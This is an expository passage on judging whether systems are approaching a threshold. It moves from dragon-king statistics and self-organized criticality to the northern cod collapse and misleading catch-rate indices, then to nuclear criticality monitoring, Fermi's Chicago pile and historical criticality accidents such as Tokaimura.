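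The physicist Didier Sornette calls events like these *dragon kings*. They are larger or more frequent than a curve fitted to the other events predicts, because an additional mechanism, such as positive feedback, amplifies them. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) presents evidence from six systems. Some of the best-known evidence comes from stock markets. According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), extreme falls from peak to trough are 10 to 100 times more frequent than the distribution of ordinary falls predicts.

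Whether small and large earthquakes come from one process matters for forecasting. If a great earthquake is only a small one that happened to keep going, as *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) explains, nothing about its beginning distinguishes it from small ones. A separate mechanism for great earthquakes might give some warning.

It is hard to show statistically that any one event is a dragon king, because power laws also produce extreme outliers. In the critical branching process, the number of chains above size s falls as s^(−1/2). If sizes follow that law, the largest event will be at least ten times the size of the second largest in 32 per cent of records, and at least 400 times in 5 per cent. Analysts can also mistake an ordinary outlier for a dragon king if they notice it first and then choose where the power law should begin.

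*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011) offers two formal tests that can detect even a single dragon king. But passing such a test shows only that the event doesn't fit the curve, which a strong outside shock could also explain. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) lists evidence from ruptured materials, extreme weather and epileptic seizures, but calls it inconclusive in several cases and says scientists still dispute whether any earthquakes qualify. In *Dragon-kings* (2012), Sornette and Ouillon are much more confident that dragon kings exist, but they also describe the field as very delicate because the data are so scarce.

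The evidence from markets is more persuasive than a claim about one remarkable event because it rests on an excess of large falls. But all of these tests work only after a dragon king has happened, so they can't be used to predict whether the first one in a record is about to occur.

### How many natural systems tune themselves

Researchers have applied self-organized criticality to solar flares, forest fires, brains and much else, often because event sizes in those systems roughly follow a power law. A power law is weak evidence for the theory. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry* objects that so many processes generate power laws that finding one hardly tests it.

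A system driven towards a threshold can also generate a power law. Suppose k climbs steadily towards one and an analyst pools all the chains from the climb. Chains of size s are common only while the cut-off is larger than s, that is, when 1 − k is less than about √(2/s). The length of that part of the climb is proportional to s^(−1/2), so the pooled sizes follow s^(−3/2) × s^(−1/2), or s^(−2), with no cut-off until k stops rising. The analyst would see a straight line on a logarithmic plot and might conclude that the system regulates itself, when it is on course to cross the threshold. Watkins and colleagues list this mechanism, which physicists call the sweeping of an instability, among the rival explanations for power laws in nature.

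One review found little solid evidence of self-organized criticality outside computer models. The 2020 review of feedback mechanisms reports compelling evidence from a gas of ultracold atoms, but concludes that the well-known models of earthquakes and forest fires are not truly critical. Unlike the toy sandpile, which loses grains only at its edge, those models lose energy throughout the system, so they swing back and forth around the critical point.

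Even the definition of self-organized criticality is unsettled. *Nonlinear Physics and Self-Organized Criticality in Astrophysics* (2026) says that there is no unique definition and lists six processes that might serve as one. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) takes the stricter view that a convincing case must include evidence that the system regulates its own distance from the critical state.

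In judging a hazard, whether a system is labeled "critical" matters less than whether the process is stable. Extrapolating from small earthquakes to large ones works whether or not the Earth's crust is truly critical.

### Tests that tell the two apart

| Test | If the system tunes itself | If something drives it towards a threshold | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare event sizes early and late in the record | The distribution stays the same | The largest events grow | Dated sizes and consistent recording |
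| Fit the smaller events and predict the larger ones in later data | The prediction holds up to the limit set by the system's size | Large events become more common than predicted | Enough data for several large events |
| Compare similar systems of different sizes | The cut-off grows with the system | The cut-off depends mainly on k | Several such systems under the same conditions |
| Follow the control parameter before and after large events | It drops after them and then recovers | It keeps moving whatever the events do | A way to measure the parameter itself |

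The first test needs many events. In the branching process, 1.8 per cent of chains exceed 100 events at k = 0.9 and 7.1 per cent at k = 0.99. An analyst would need about 240 chains from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. In the second test, a lack of large events means little unless the fit predicted at least three, because even when three are expected, none will occur about 5 per cent of the time by chance. Small laboratory experiments have the same problem. *Patterns and Collective Behavior in Granular Media* says that reliably verifying self-organized criticality requires a very large number of avalanches and a large apparatus.

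Comparing systems of different sizes won't work where size is the control parameter, as it was for Fermi's pile. The fourth test is the most direct, and it can work with few events because it doesn't rely on the shape of a distribution. Where something accumulates and then escapes in bursts, as strain does in the Earth's crust, an analyst can also compare how much has gone in with how much recorded events have released. Larger events or a gradual leak must account for any shortfall, so the analyst must also estimate the leak.

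Changes in what people record can also distort the first two tests. In Infoplease's table, the number of magnitude 4 to 4.9 earthquakes rises from 8,045 in 2000 to 13,917 in 2005 and falls to 6,805 in 2009, while the number between 7 and 7.9 stays between 10 and 16. The swings probably reflect changes in how many small earthquakes the catalogue included. Someone who extrapolated from the 2009 total alone would have predicted about nine earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more that year, but there were 17.

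## Whether the record measures the danger: the northern cod

A long, careful record can still measure the wrong thing. In the late 1980s, trawlers off Newfoundland and Labrador caught more and more cod for the same amount of fishing, even as the number of cod fell. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and did not reopen it commercially for 32 years.

### From the peak catch to the closure

Fishermen had worked the northern cod since about 1481, and in the century before 1950 they landed an average of about 250,000 tons a year. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, saw no obvious sign in that record that the fish were becoming scarcer. But most of the fishing had been in shallow water. After 1950, powerful trawlers began to reach the deeper areas where cod gather to spawn, so the earlier record came from a much lighter kind of fishing.

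The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Catches fell through the 1970s, and inshore landings dropped to their lowest level in centuries. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 miles of its coast and aimed to limit the annual catch to about 20 per cent of the fishable stock. The stock grew, and Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, estimate that the population aged three and over increased by 60 per cent between 1980 and 1985. By 1988 the catch limit was 266,000 tonnes, according to Forward's *In cod we trust* (2026).

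Late that year, using better methods and two more years of data, government scientists found that fishing had been killing cod at least twice as fast as planned since 1977. In February 1990, Harris and the rest of the review panel estimated the fishing mortality rate, F, at 0.45 or higher. If fishing were the only cause of death, a share e^(−F) of the fish would survive each year, so an F of 0.45 would remove about 36 per cent of them. The panel wanted F cut immediately to 0.30 (26 per cent) and then to 0.20 (18 per cent), but it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

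The fishery closed two years later, which eliminated about 30,000 jobs. According to *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021), the department at first expected the closure to last two years. But the total weight of spawning fish kept falling until 1995.

### How a catch rate becomes a count of fish

Scientists canncount the cod in the sea, so they reconstruct past numbers by adding up the catches from each year class (all the fish born in one year) and allowing for natural deaths. This works well once nearly all of a year class has died. For fish that are still alive, they need another measure of abundance. The Canadian assessments of the 1980s had two, a yearly survey by research vessels and the trawlers' *catch per unit effort*, such as tonnes per hour of fishing, adjusted for vessel type, area and season.

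To turn a catch rate into an estimate of abundance, an analyst has to assume how the two are related. A general form is

index = q × N^b

where N is the number of fish and q is the *catchability*, which sets how much one unit of effort catches. The usual assumption is that b equals one, so that the index halves when the fish halve. If b is below one, the index falls more slowly than the population.

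| Fall in the number of fish | Fall in index, b = 1 | Fall in index, b = 0.5 | Fall in index, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 19% |
| 80% | 80% | 55% | 38% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% | 59% |

If b is 0.3, an analyst who assumes it is 1 will believe that 62 of every 100 fish remain when only 20 do. Fishery scientists call this *hyperstability*, meaning that an index of abundance stays high while the population falls. It is likely wherever fish gather in dense groups and boats seek them out, because a captain can keep filling the net from the remaining groups as fish disappear from the water between those groups.

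When b is between zero and one, an index falls more slowly than the stock, but it still falls. The trawlers' index rose from 1988 to 1990 while the stock was shrinking, so catchability must have increased. In 1999 the fisheries scientists George Rose and David Kulka explained that the remaining cod had crowded into one migration corridor and the fleet had followed them, so catch rates increased as the stock shrank.

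The scientists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that b was about 0.4 to 0.5 for these trawlers. Murphy and Shelton reject this. They find that the points for 1978 to 1988 lie reasonably close to a straight line through zero, as they should if b is one, and that the points from 1989 onwards lie above it. If they are right, the problem was harder to foresee. An analyst can estimate a steady b from past data and correct for it, but ten years of close agreement between catch rates and the amount of fish did not show that the relationship was about to change.

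### What the research surveys showed

A research vessel tows its net at places chosen by a sampling plan, including places where no captain would choose to fish. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings (1996) sorted the survey tows by the weight of cod in each.

| Cod in the tow | Share of tows, 1981 | Share of tows, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
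| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| Over 500 kg | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

The middle group nearly vanished over eleven years, while the share of very rich tows did not change until after 1992, when it dropped to zero. Crews trawling the richest patches would have noticed little change. Hutchings proposes that the stock contained a small, constant number of dense groups, which drew in fish from surrounding water where cod were sparser. On this account, as the stock shrank, a larger share of it was where boats were fishing, so each hour of trawling killed a larger share of the remaining cod.

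Scientists disagree about whether the fish also moved. Hutchings found no shift in the distribution of the stock. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, argue that the cod moved south in the early 1990s, and that the pattern did not come from boats fishing out one local group after another. Crowding would have kept catch rates high in either case.

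The surveys also had faults. The 1986 survey gave an abnormally high result, which was the main reason the 1987 assessment was too high. Later surveys found large numbers of young cod born in 1986 and 1987, but these fish had disappeared from the surveys by the age of five or six. Harris's panel distrusted both sources of data and asked for additional measures, including an index of catch rates from the inshore fishery.

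### How much blame the catch rates deserve

Many accounts of the northern cod collapse hold that scientists relied too much on catch rates, assumed the wrong relationship between catch rates and the number of fish, and so allowed too much fishing. Harris wrote of scientists "lulled by false data signals". Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, tested this explanation by re-estimating the historical population from research surveys alone and comparing the result with estimates that also used catch rates. Shelton found that catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relationship was a significant factor in the collapse.

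The earlier review by Murphy and Shelton explains how that could be. Catch rates distorted the assessments most in the early 1980s, when the scientists had combined data from the fleets that fished before 1977 with data from the very different fleet that came afterwards. They corrected this in 1985, and in the 1988 assessment the survey carried about seven times as much weight as the catch rates. Murphy and Shelton both worked for the department whose assessments were under attack, and they plainly resented the suggestion that its scientists had bent their findings to suit policy. Still, they describe what each assessment did with its data, unlike critics who plotted only raw catch rates against biomass.

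Not all the warnings of the time were sound either. In 1986 a scientist named Winters argued in a working paper that the assessments had misused catch rates and overestimated the stock since the late 1970s. The paper's corrected index showed the stock falling between 1983 and 1985, but later estimates show that it grew in those years. Inshore fishermen also complained of poor catches, which Murphy and Shelton attribute mainly to weak year classes from 1976 and 1977. Harris thought this scepticism should nevertheless have prompted a closer look at the assessments. The discovery in 1988 that fishing had been twice as heavy as planned supports that view.

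The claim that catch rates caused the collapse therefore looks too strong. But catch rates did stay high while the stock was shrinking in the late 1980s. The trawlers' index fell steeply only in 1991, so anyone watching only that index would have had at most a year's warning before the closure.

### A threshold or plain overfishing

A stock can collapse simply because people catch fish faster than the survivors can replace them. The cod population had a threshold of its own only if something else went wrong at low numbers. The usual candidate is *depensation*, in which population growth per fish falls as the population shrinks, perhaps because predators take a larger share of the few fish left. If growth becomes negative below some number of fish, a population that falls below that number will die out even without fishing.

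Schijns and colleagues assume a mild form of depensation in their model but do not test for it. Without depensation, a stock of size B grows at a rate of r(1 − B/k) per unit of stock, where k is its unfished size and r its fastest possible growth rate. When B is below a quarter of k, they multiply this rate by 4B/k. A stock at 5 per cent of k therefore still grows, but only a fifth as fast as it otherwise would.

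In 2019 fisheries scientists reported depensation caused by predators in the collapsed cod of the southern Gulf of St Lawrence. Three other studies, covering the northern cod or larger groups of stocks, found no sign of it. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993 in *Why do fish stocks collapse?* and detected no earlier drop in the number of young fish. This is much stronger evidence than the weak ecosystem tests described above, because their test would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20 per cent. They also studied 20 North Atlantic stocks in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* and concluded that spawners could still produce many potential replacements at low numbers. Regular (2025) found no sign of depensation in northern cod in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, even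 at the lowest spawning stock on record, but suspects that the stock never fell far enough to reveal it.

A rule for setting catches can create a threshold that the fish stock would not have on its own. Suppose a stock would level off at 100 units without fishing and grows by 0.2 × B × (1 − B/100) units a year, where B is its current size. If boats take 6 per cent of the stock each year, it settles at 70 and returns there from any lower level above zero. If boats instead take a fixed 4.2 units, which is 6 per cent of 70, the stock can still settle at 70, but there is a second, unstable balance point at 30. Below 30 the stock grows by less than 4.2 units a year, so the quota drives it to zero. As the quota rises, the two balance points move closer together. They merge at 50 when the quota reaches 5, which is a bifurcation, and above 5 there is no balance point.

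A hyperstable index can make a safe catch rule dangerous. Suppose managers aim to take 6 per cent of the stock a year, but they estimate the stock from catch rates with b at 0.3, and the estimate is right when the stock is at 70. The tipping point is then at a stock of about 16, where they take about 17 per cent a year while believing they take 6.

Myers and colleagues found that fishing mortality rose as the stocks collapsed. This fits the mechanism but does not prove it, because a fishing mortality (F) of 0.45 was probably enough to deplete the northern cod without any tipping point. The evidence that fishing became more destructive as the fish became fewer is much better than the evidence for a threshold in the cod's biology, which is weak.

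Cold water and hunger may also have killed many cod. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the natural mortality rate of cod aged five and over jumped from below 0.4 to about 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At a rate of 0.4, 67 per cent of fish survive natural causes for a year, compared with 8 per cent at 2.5. The jump coincided with the coldest period in seven decades, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Hutchings, however, names excessive fishing as the only significant cause of the cod's collapse.

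Part of this dispute is about how many fish died from fishing and how many from natural causes. If boats discard or fail to report some of their catch, a model's estimate of natural deaths can wrongly include those fish. The department's model allows for incomplete reporting, though perhaps not enough. However, the spawning stock kept falling for about three years after the moratorium began, which is hard to explain by catches alone. Most likely, years of heavy fishing left a small stock, and poor conditions then killed most of the remaining fish.

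### A slow recovery and a lower limit

Fishing mortality has been below 0.05 since 2004, but natural mortality has averaged 0.47 since 1995. Regular considers the shortage of capelin the biggest obstacle to recovery and finds no evidence that seals are holding back the spawning stock. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) sets its capelin limit at 155,000 tonnes in the spring survey, the amount needed to keep cod at their own limit with no cod fishing. The long wait for recovery looks like hysteresis, in which a system stays in its new state after the original pressure has gone, but the food supply had also changed. Two neighbouring stocks have done worse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada has classed the cod off Newfoundland's south coast as critical since 2000, and the northern Gulf of St Lawrence stock was at 30 per cent of its limit in 2025.

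A stock is critical when its spawning biomass, the total weight of its spawning fish, is below a limit that marks serious harm. For northern cod, the limit used to be the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. In 2023 Fisheries and Oceans Canada extended its model back to 1954 and reset the limit to 40 per cent of the biomass that would give the largest sustainable catch. The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as roughly 40 per cent higher than the new one, and concludes that under the new limit the stock had not been critical since 2016.

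Regular argued for keeping a limit based on the number of young fish because it was steadier. Across models with different assumptions about natural deaths, that kind of limit varied by 48,000 tonnes, while the new kind varied by about 260,000 tonnes.

The 2024 assessment put the spawning stock at 1.2 times the new limit, a level that would have been below the old limit. It also estimated a 62 per cent chance that the stock would decline by 2027 even with no fishing. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, and the stock grew, helped by warmer water and more capelin. The biomass figures below come from the 2026 assessment, and the quotas from SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*.

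| Year | Spawning biomass (tonnes) | Multiple of the limit | Commercial quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 338,000 | 1.4 | 18,000 |
| 2025 | 449,000 | 1.9 | 38,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.3 | 59,000 |

The 2026 biomass could plausibly be between 423,000 and 696,000 tonnes. The department gives a 70 per cent chance that the stock is in its Healthy Zone, which begins at twice the limit.

People also disagree about how heavily the stock is now fished. A scientist quoted by Forward says boats take 5 to 7 per cent of it, while the fishermen's union gives 12 per cent in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). Much of the gap may come from the choice of year. The reported catch in 2025 was about 6 per cent of the spawning biomass, and the 2026 quota is about 11 per cent. Neither figure includes all the recreational catch, which Oceans North (2026),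 a conservation group, says may add thousands of tonnes.

### Checking an index before relying on it

The cod case suggests comparing any index with an independent one that has different weaknesses. Winters wanted to weight the trawlers' catch rates by the survey results, and Murphy and Shelton objected that this would destroy the independence of the two measures. A disagreement between the two is a reason to investigate, because either can be wrong. In 1986 the survey index rose sharply while the catch rate barely moved, and later estimates agree with the catch rate. From 1988 to 1990 the catch rate was misleading. In several years the scientists averaged the two resulting estimates of fishing mortality, which doesn't explain why they differ.

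The department faces a similar disagreement now. Scientists tag cod and count how many tags fishermen send back. Returns should have risen as catches rose, but they did not. Taken at face value, the tags imply lighter fishing than the catches and surveys do. The department left out all tag data from 2020 onwards, which made its model more stable, but it does not know why returns are low. Its estimate of the 2022 spawning biomass has meanwhile fallen from 462,000 tonnes in the 2024 assessment to 284,000 in the 2026 one, a revision almost as large as the whole increase since 2024.

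A useful index should also change as the danger grows. The total catch can stay high while cod decline, because people can fish harder. In Trinity Bay, the catch from cod traps rose between 1987 and 1990, but Murphy and Shelton calculate that fishing effort there rose four- to sixfold. A trawler's catch rate can also stay high if the remaining fish crowd together. The share of survey tows with at least 100 kg of cod is a better index because it falls as the fish thin out. It fell from 24 per cent in 1981 to 3 per cent in 1992.

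The official measure of the stock's health can also fail. If cod start to die faster from natural causes, the model lowers its estimate of the biomass that gives the largest sustainable catch. The limit then falls, and the same weight of fish looks healthier. The department says the stock's status has tended to improve from one assessment to the next by more than the biomass justifies. Dividing biomass by status gives a limit of about 276,000 tonnes in the 2024 assessment and 238,000 in the 2026 one. The 2026 stock is 1.96 times the 2024 limit, which would put it just short of the Healthy Zone. This comparison is rough because the model also changed.

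In *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), Oceana Canada argues that the classification has changed more than the stock. It goes too far when it denies that cod have meaningfully increased, since the latest estimates show a 60 per cent rise in two years. But for anyone watching for another collapse, the biomass in tonnes is still worth following alongside the official status, because a rise in natural deaths would reduce it.

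## Measuring the approach to nuclear criticality

A neutron counter beside a tank of uranium or plutonium is a better guide to the approach to criticality than a trawler's catch rate was to the number of cod, because the counter responds directly to k, the neutron multiplication factor. Even so, many accidents happened in plants where nobody was using a counter. A few also happened in laboratories while one was in use.

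### What sets k in a tank

Processing plants dissolve uranium and plutonium in acid to purify them or turn them into fuel. Safety training covers five factors that affect how many neutrons in the solution go on to split a nucleus: mass, concentration, moderation, shape and reflection.

Adding fissile material (the kinds of uranium and plutonium that slow neutrons can split) raises k, provided the solution is not too dilute. In a very dilute solution, the water absorbs so many neutrons that no quantity of the solution will go critical.

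Water can also promote a chain reaction. Neutrons leave a fission at high speed, and the hydrogen in water slows them down, a process called moderation, which makes them much more likely to split another nucleus. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian study published by Los Alamos, estimates that the plutonium ingots in one accident would have needed a mass of about 9.2 kg to go critical as a sphere. For the accidents with plutonium solutions, its estimates range from about 0.7 to 1.4 kg.

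A sphere has the smallest surface for its volume, so it leaks the fewest neutrons. Thin layers and narrow pipes leak far more. In December 1958, plutonium had collected in a Los Alamos tank in a layer of solvent about a fifth as deep as it was wide. A layer of that shape needs about 3.5 times as much plutonium as a sphere to become critical. According to an account on the Federation of American Scientists website, starting a stirrer briefly changed the layer's shape and made it critical, which killed one person.

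Reflection matters because it sends some escaping neutrons back into the tank. Surrounding water reflects many of them, and so does a person standing next to the tank.

### What the log shows and what a counter shows

Suppose workers add solution to a tank in batches and k rises with each one. After every transfer, the tank stays cool and the workers record no accident. But a neutron counter near the tank gives a higher reading each time, because each neutron from a steady source leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total. Engineers call this *subcritical multiplication*.

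| k | Accidents in the log | Multiplication | Inverse of multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 |

The multiplication grows without limit as the system approaches criticality, which makes it hard to extrapolate. Its inverse, 1 − k, falls to zero, so workers can plot the inverse against the number of batches and extend the line until it reaches zero. If the inverse is 0.5 after five batches and 0.2 after eight, a straight line predicts criticality at the tenth.

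Real plots of the inverse count rate are curved. If the inverse falls faster with each batch, a straight line through the earlier readings overshoots the true critical point, and an operator who relies on it will add too much. The safe procedure is to take a new reading after every addition and to add only part of the amount that the line predicts would reach criticality.

### How Fermi's group found the critical layer

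Fermi's group used this method in the autumn of 1942 to find how many layers of graphite and uranium the Chicago pile needed. Each night the builders left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity (Fermi 1952, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*). They needed no separate neutron source because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously.

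Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil reading. The inverse of the reading alone would have been misleading, because a bigger pile contains more uranium to emit neutrons and loses fewer from its centre, so the reading would rise even in a material that could never go critical. In a material whose k would be exactly one in an infinitely large pile, the reading would grow as the square of the radius. Fermi's figure would therefore stay constant in such a material, but would fall to zero as a pile approached criticality.

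The first three columns below come from Fermi's measurements. The last extends a straight line through each row and the row above it.

| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

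Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer, and the group stopped at the 57th. The early predictions were too low, which is the safe direction for an error. The correction for size made a large difference at first. Without it, the readings at layers 15 and 29 would have predicted criticality at about layer 32.

*The First Reactor* (1982), an official history from the U.S. Department of Energy, credits Fermi with predicting the critical point days ahead, almost to the exact brick. That may be a little generous, since a straight-line extrapolation at layer 51 was still off by about two layers. Fermi could have done better by drawing a curve, though.

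The group could not have predicted the critical point as well by calculation alone. They had tested about thirty smaller piles and used the results to estimate how large the real one should be. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is small, but at least five times the 0.0006 by which k exceeded one in the finished pile. Builders who relied on those estimates and took no readings could have passed the critical point unexpectedly.

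Well before the pile reached the critical layer, the builders began keeping neutron-absorbing cadmium strips in it as a precaution, removing them once a day to take a reading. Herbert Anderson, who led the night shift, finished the last layers on 1 December. In an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, he recalls agreeing with Fermi beforehand to lock the strips in place and go home. He also says that experiments are very rarely so completely understood, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting other hazards to be as predictable.

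The next day George Weil, one of the physicists, pulled the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, and Fermi marked in advance where the pen on the recorder would stop. In mid-afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and this time the count kept climbing. The pile ran for 28 minutes. The time the count took to level off also showed how close the pile was to critical, since Fermi notes that the count takes a long time to settle when k is just below one.

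### Why the pile grew slowly

If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a pile just above critical would be very hard to control. A neutron in a graphite pile lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. At k = 1.0006, each generation is 0.06 per cent larger than the one before, so the intensity would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 0.001/0.0006 seconds, or about 1.7 seconds. Fermi gives the actual growth time as about two minutes.

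The difference comes from the 0.65 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, from fragments of the split nuclei. Their average delay is about 13 seconds, which adds 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, to the average generation time for all neutrons. Dividing 0.085 by 0.0006 gives about 140 seconds, close to Fermi's figure. The reaction in the pile grew by well under a factor of three in one minute, whereas without delayed neutrons it would in theory have grown by a factor of trillions.

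Growth stays this slow only while the excess of k over one is well below the delayed fraction. Engineers call an excess equal to that fraction one dollar, and divide it into 100 cents. Uranium deposits in two tanks at a fuel plant in Novosibirsk went critical six times in 26 hours in May 1997, and McLaughlin and colleagues give estimates for the first three bursts:

| Excess over critical | Time for the power to double |
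|---|---|
| 67 cents | 1.5 seconds |
| 9 cents | 77 seconds |
| 5 cents | 147 seconds |

The Chicago pile's excess reactivity was also about 9 cents, and Fermi reports that its intensity doubled roughly every minute. An operator has time to push a rod back in when the excess is 9 cents, but hardly any time when it is 67 cents.

### Sixty accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 accidental bursts, 38 of them in experiments and research reactors. People there meant to approach or reach criticality and usually had instruments for following the approach, but the measurements did not always protect them.

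At Los Alamos in December 1949, an operator tested two new control rods one at a time, which was safe because the rod left in place kept the reactor subcritical. Then the operator pulled both out together. The reactivity rose 3 cents above the one-dollar threshold, with a growth time of 0.16 seconds. Nobody noticed immediately, because every instrument except a thermometer was off.

In 1951, a team at Hanford, in Washington State, brought a sphere of plutonium solution towards criticality by withdrawing a cadmium rod in steps, but did not wait long enough between them. The neutron count takes longer to settle as k nears one, so a reading taken too soon makes a system look further from critical than it is. In 1954, experimenters at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were slowly adding uranium solution to a cylinder when the neutron-absorbing rod in the middle came loose and tipped over. This suddenly raised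 k, and readings taken with the rod upright could not have predicted the increase.

The other 22 accidents happened in process plants, where nobody intended to go near criticality, and they killed nine people. In 21 of them the fissile material was in a solution or slurry. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the education committee of the American Nuclear Society's Nuclear Criticality Safety Division, explains that mixing fissile material with liquid greatly reduces the amount needed for criticality, and that liquids leak and flow into unexpected places.

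Plants handled significant amounts of fissile material for about a decade before the first reported accident. Of the 22 reported accidents, 15 happened between 1957 and 1965. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the lack of earlier accidents to the small scale of the work and the limited material available. Anyone reassured by that record in 1952 was relying on experience with much smaller operations than those about to begin.

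Two of the plant accidents followed long series of transfers that all seemed the same. At Windscale in England, workers recovered plutonium from scrap in batches of about 300 grams, roughly half the smallest amount that can go critical, and the solution was too dilute to go critical in any quantity. But a layer of solvent had been trapped in one vessel, perhaps for as long as two years, and it extracted a little plutonium from each batch that passed through. By August 1970 the solvent held about 2.15 kg of plutonium. The transfer that set off the accident had probably added only about 30 grams.

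A counter beside that vessel could have given warning. According to calculations reported by McLaughlin and colleagues, the mixture was most reactive for a few seconds after each transfer, and 10 to 15 dollars less reactive once the liquids had separated. For plutonium, a dollar is only about 0.2 per cent of k. So by the end k was probably about 0.97 or 0.98 even when the vessel was at rest, and the vessel would have multiplied the neutrons from a source there by roughly 30 to 50.

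At Novosibirsk, workers sent used etching solution to the two tanks up to 300 times a year. They did not measure how much uranium it contained, because the tanks were thin slabs that were supposed to leak too many neutrons to go critical. Uranium slowly settled at the bottom, and the walls bulged until a slab designed to be 100 mm thick inside had reached 132 mm in places. In 1996 staff found 5.5 kg of uranium oxide in another vessel on the same line, but they did not search the tanks.

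McLaughlin and colleagues found that every plant accident had several causes, with human actions the dominant one. They attribute none solely to equipment failure and none to a safety analyst's faulty calculation. Often people did not know what was in the vessel. Before the first plant accident, at Mayak in the Soviet Union in 1953, the log listed a vessel as empty. Two operators made transfers that should have left it with 624 grams of plutonium, already above the 500-gram limit, but it ended up with 842 grams.

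Unexpected physics could also have caused some of these accidents, so specialists checked the reported conditions against known critical amounts. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999) covers 21 plant accidents. The accident descriptions were too sketchy for detailed computer models, but simple hand calculations supported the descriptions. McLaughlin and colleagues give a version that includes the Tokaimura accident, which happened days after the conference where the 1999 study appeared, and leaves out Novosibirsk for lack of detail. They converted the contents of each vessel into an equivalent sphere and compared its mass with experimental values. The results were consistent with the thresholds found in earlier experiments. The masses agreed reasonably well in 18 of 21 cases. In the other three, the reported mass looked too small, but neutron reflection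 could explain two of them and an uncertain mass estimate the third.

### Tokaimura

In September 1999, three workers at a plant in Tokaimura, a village north-east of Tokyo, were preparing uranium solution for the experimental reactor Joyo. The company, JCO, usually handled uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, but this batch contained 18.8 per cent. The IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) gives the licensed limit at that enrichment as 2.4 kg of uranium. The approved procedure also sent the solution into a column too narrow for it to go critical.

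JCO had been taking shortcuts for years. According to the French atomic energy commission (CEA), workers began dissolving uranium in buckets in 1993, and in 1996 JCO extended the practice to impure uranium. Nuke Info Tokyo's *JCO Criticality Accident* adds that from 1995 they mixed the solution in storage columns not meant for mixing. Using buckets saved about an hour, and none of these changes caused a criticality accident.

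CEA says JCO's own safety group approved the first two changes. But NRC (2000), the US nuclear regulator's review of the accident, says the production and quality divisions approved JCO's unofficial procedure without the safety division. Either way, JCO did not ask the Japanese regulator.

In 1999 the workers replaced the columns with a precipitation tank 45 cm across. The tank had a stirrer and made it easier to fill the product containers, because the tap under the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor. On 29 September they poured four batches of 2.4 kg into the tank through a funnel. The tank held four times the licensed limit overnight without going critical. The next morning they added two more batches, and at about 10:35, when they had nearly finished pouring the seventh, the alarms sounded. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident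 Investigation Committee* (1999) puts the uranium in the tank at about 16.6 kg.

The shortcuts of the previous six years had kept the narrow columns, so they were no evidence that the tank was safe. The six uneventful pours were evidence only about smaller amounts. A neutron source and a counter beside the tank would have shown neutron multiplication rising with each pour, but the site's alarm system had only gamma-ray monitors.

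After an intense burst, the reaction continued for about 20 hours. Water in a cooling jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into the solution, so teams of workers took turns outside the building to open the pipes and drain the jacket. When part of the water ran out, the power fell to about a quarter and levelled off. The reaction stopped only after they forced the rest out with argon gas. They then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to keep the reaction from restarting.

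The worker who had held the funnel died 82 days after the accident, and the one who had poured the solution died after 210 days. The third, who had been at a desk a few metres away, survived. Authorities evacuated about 160 people living nearby and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors.

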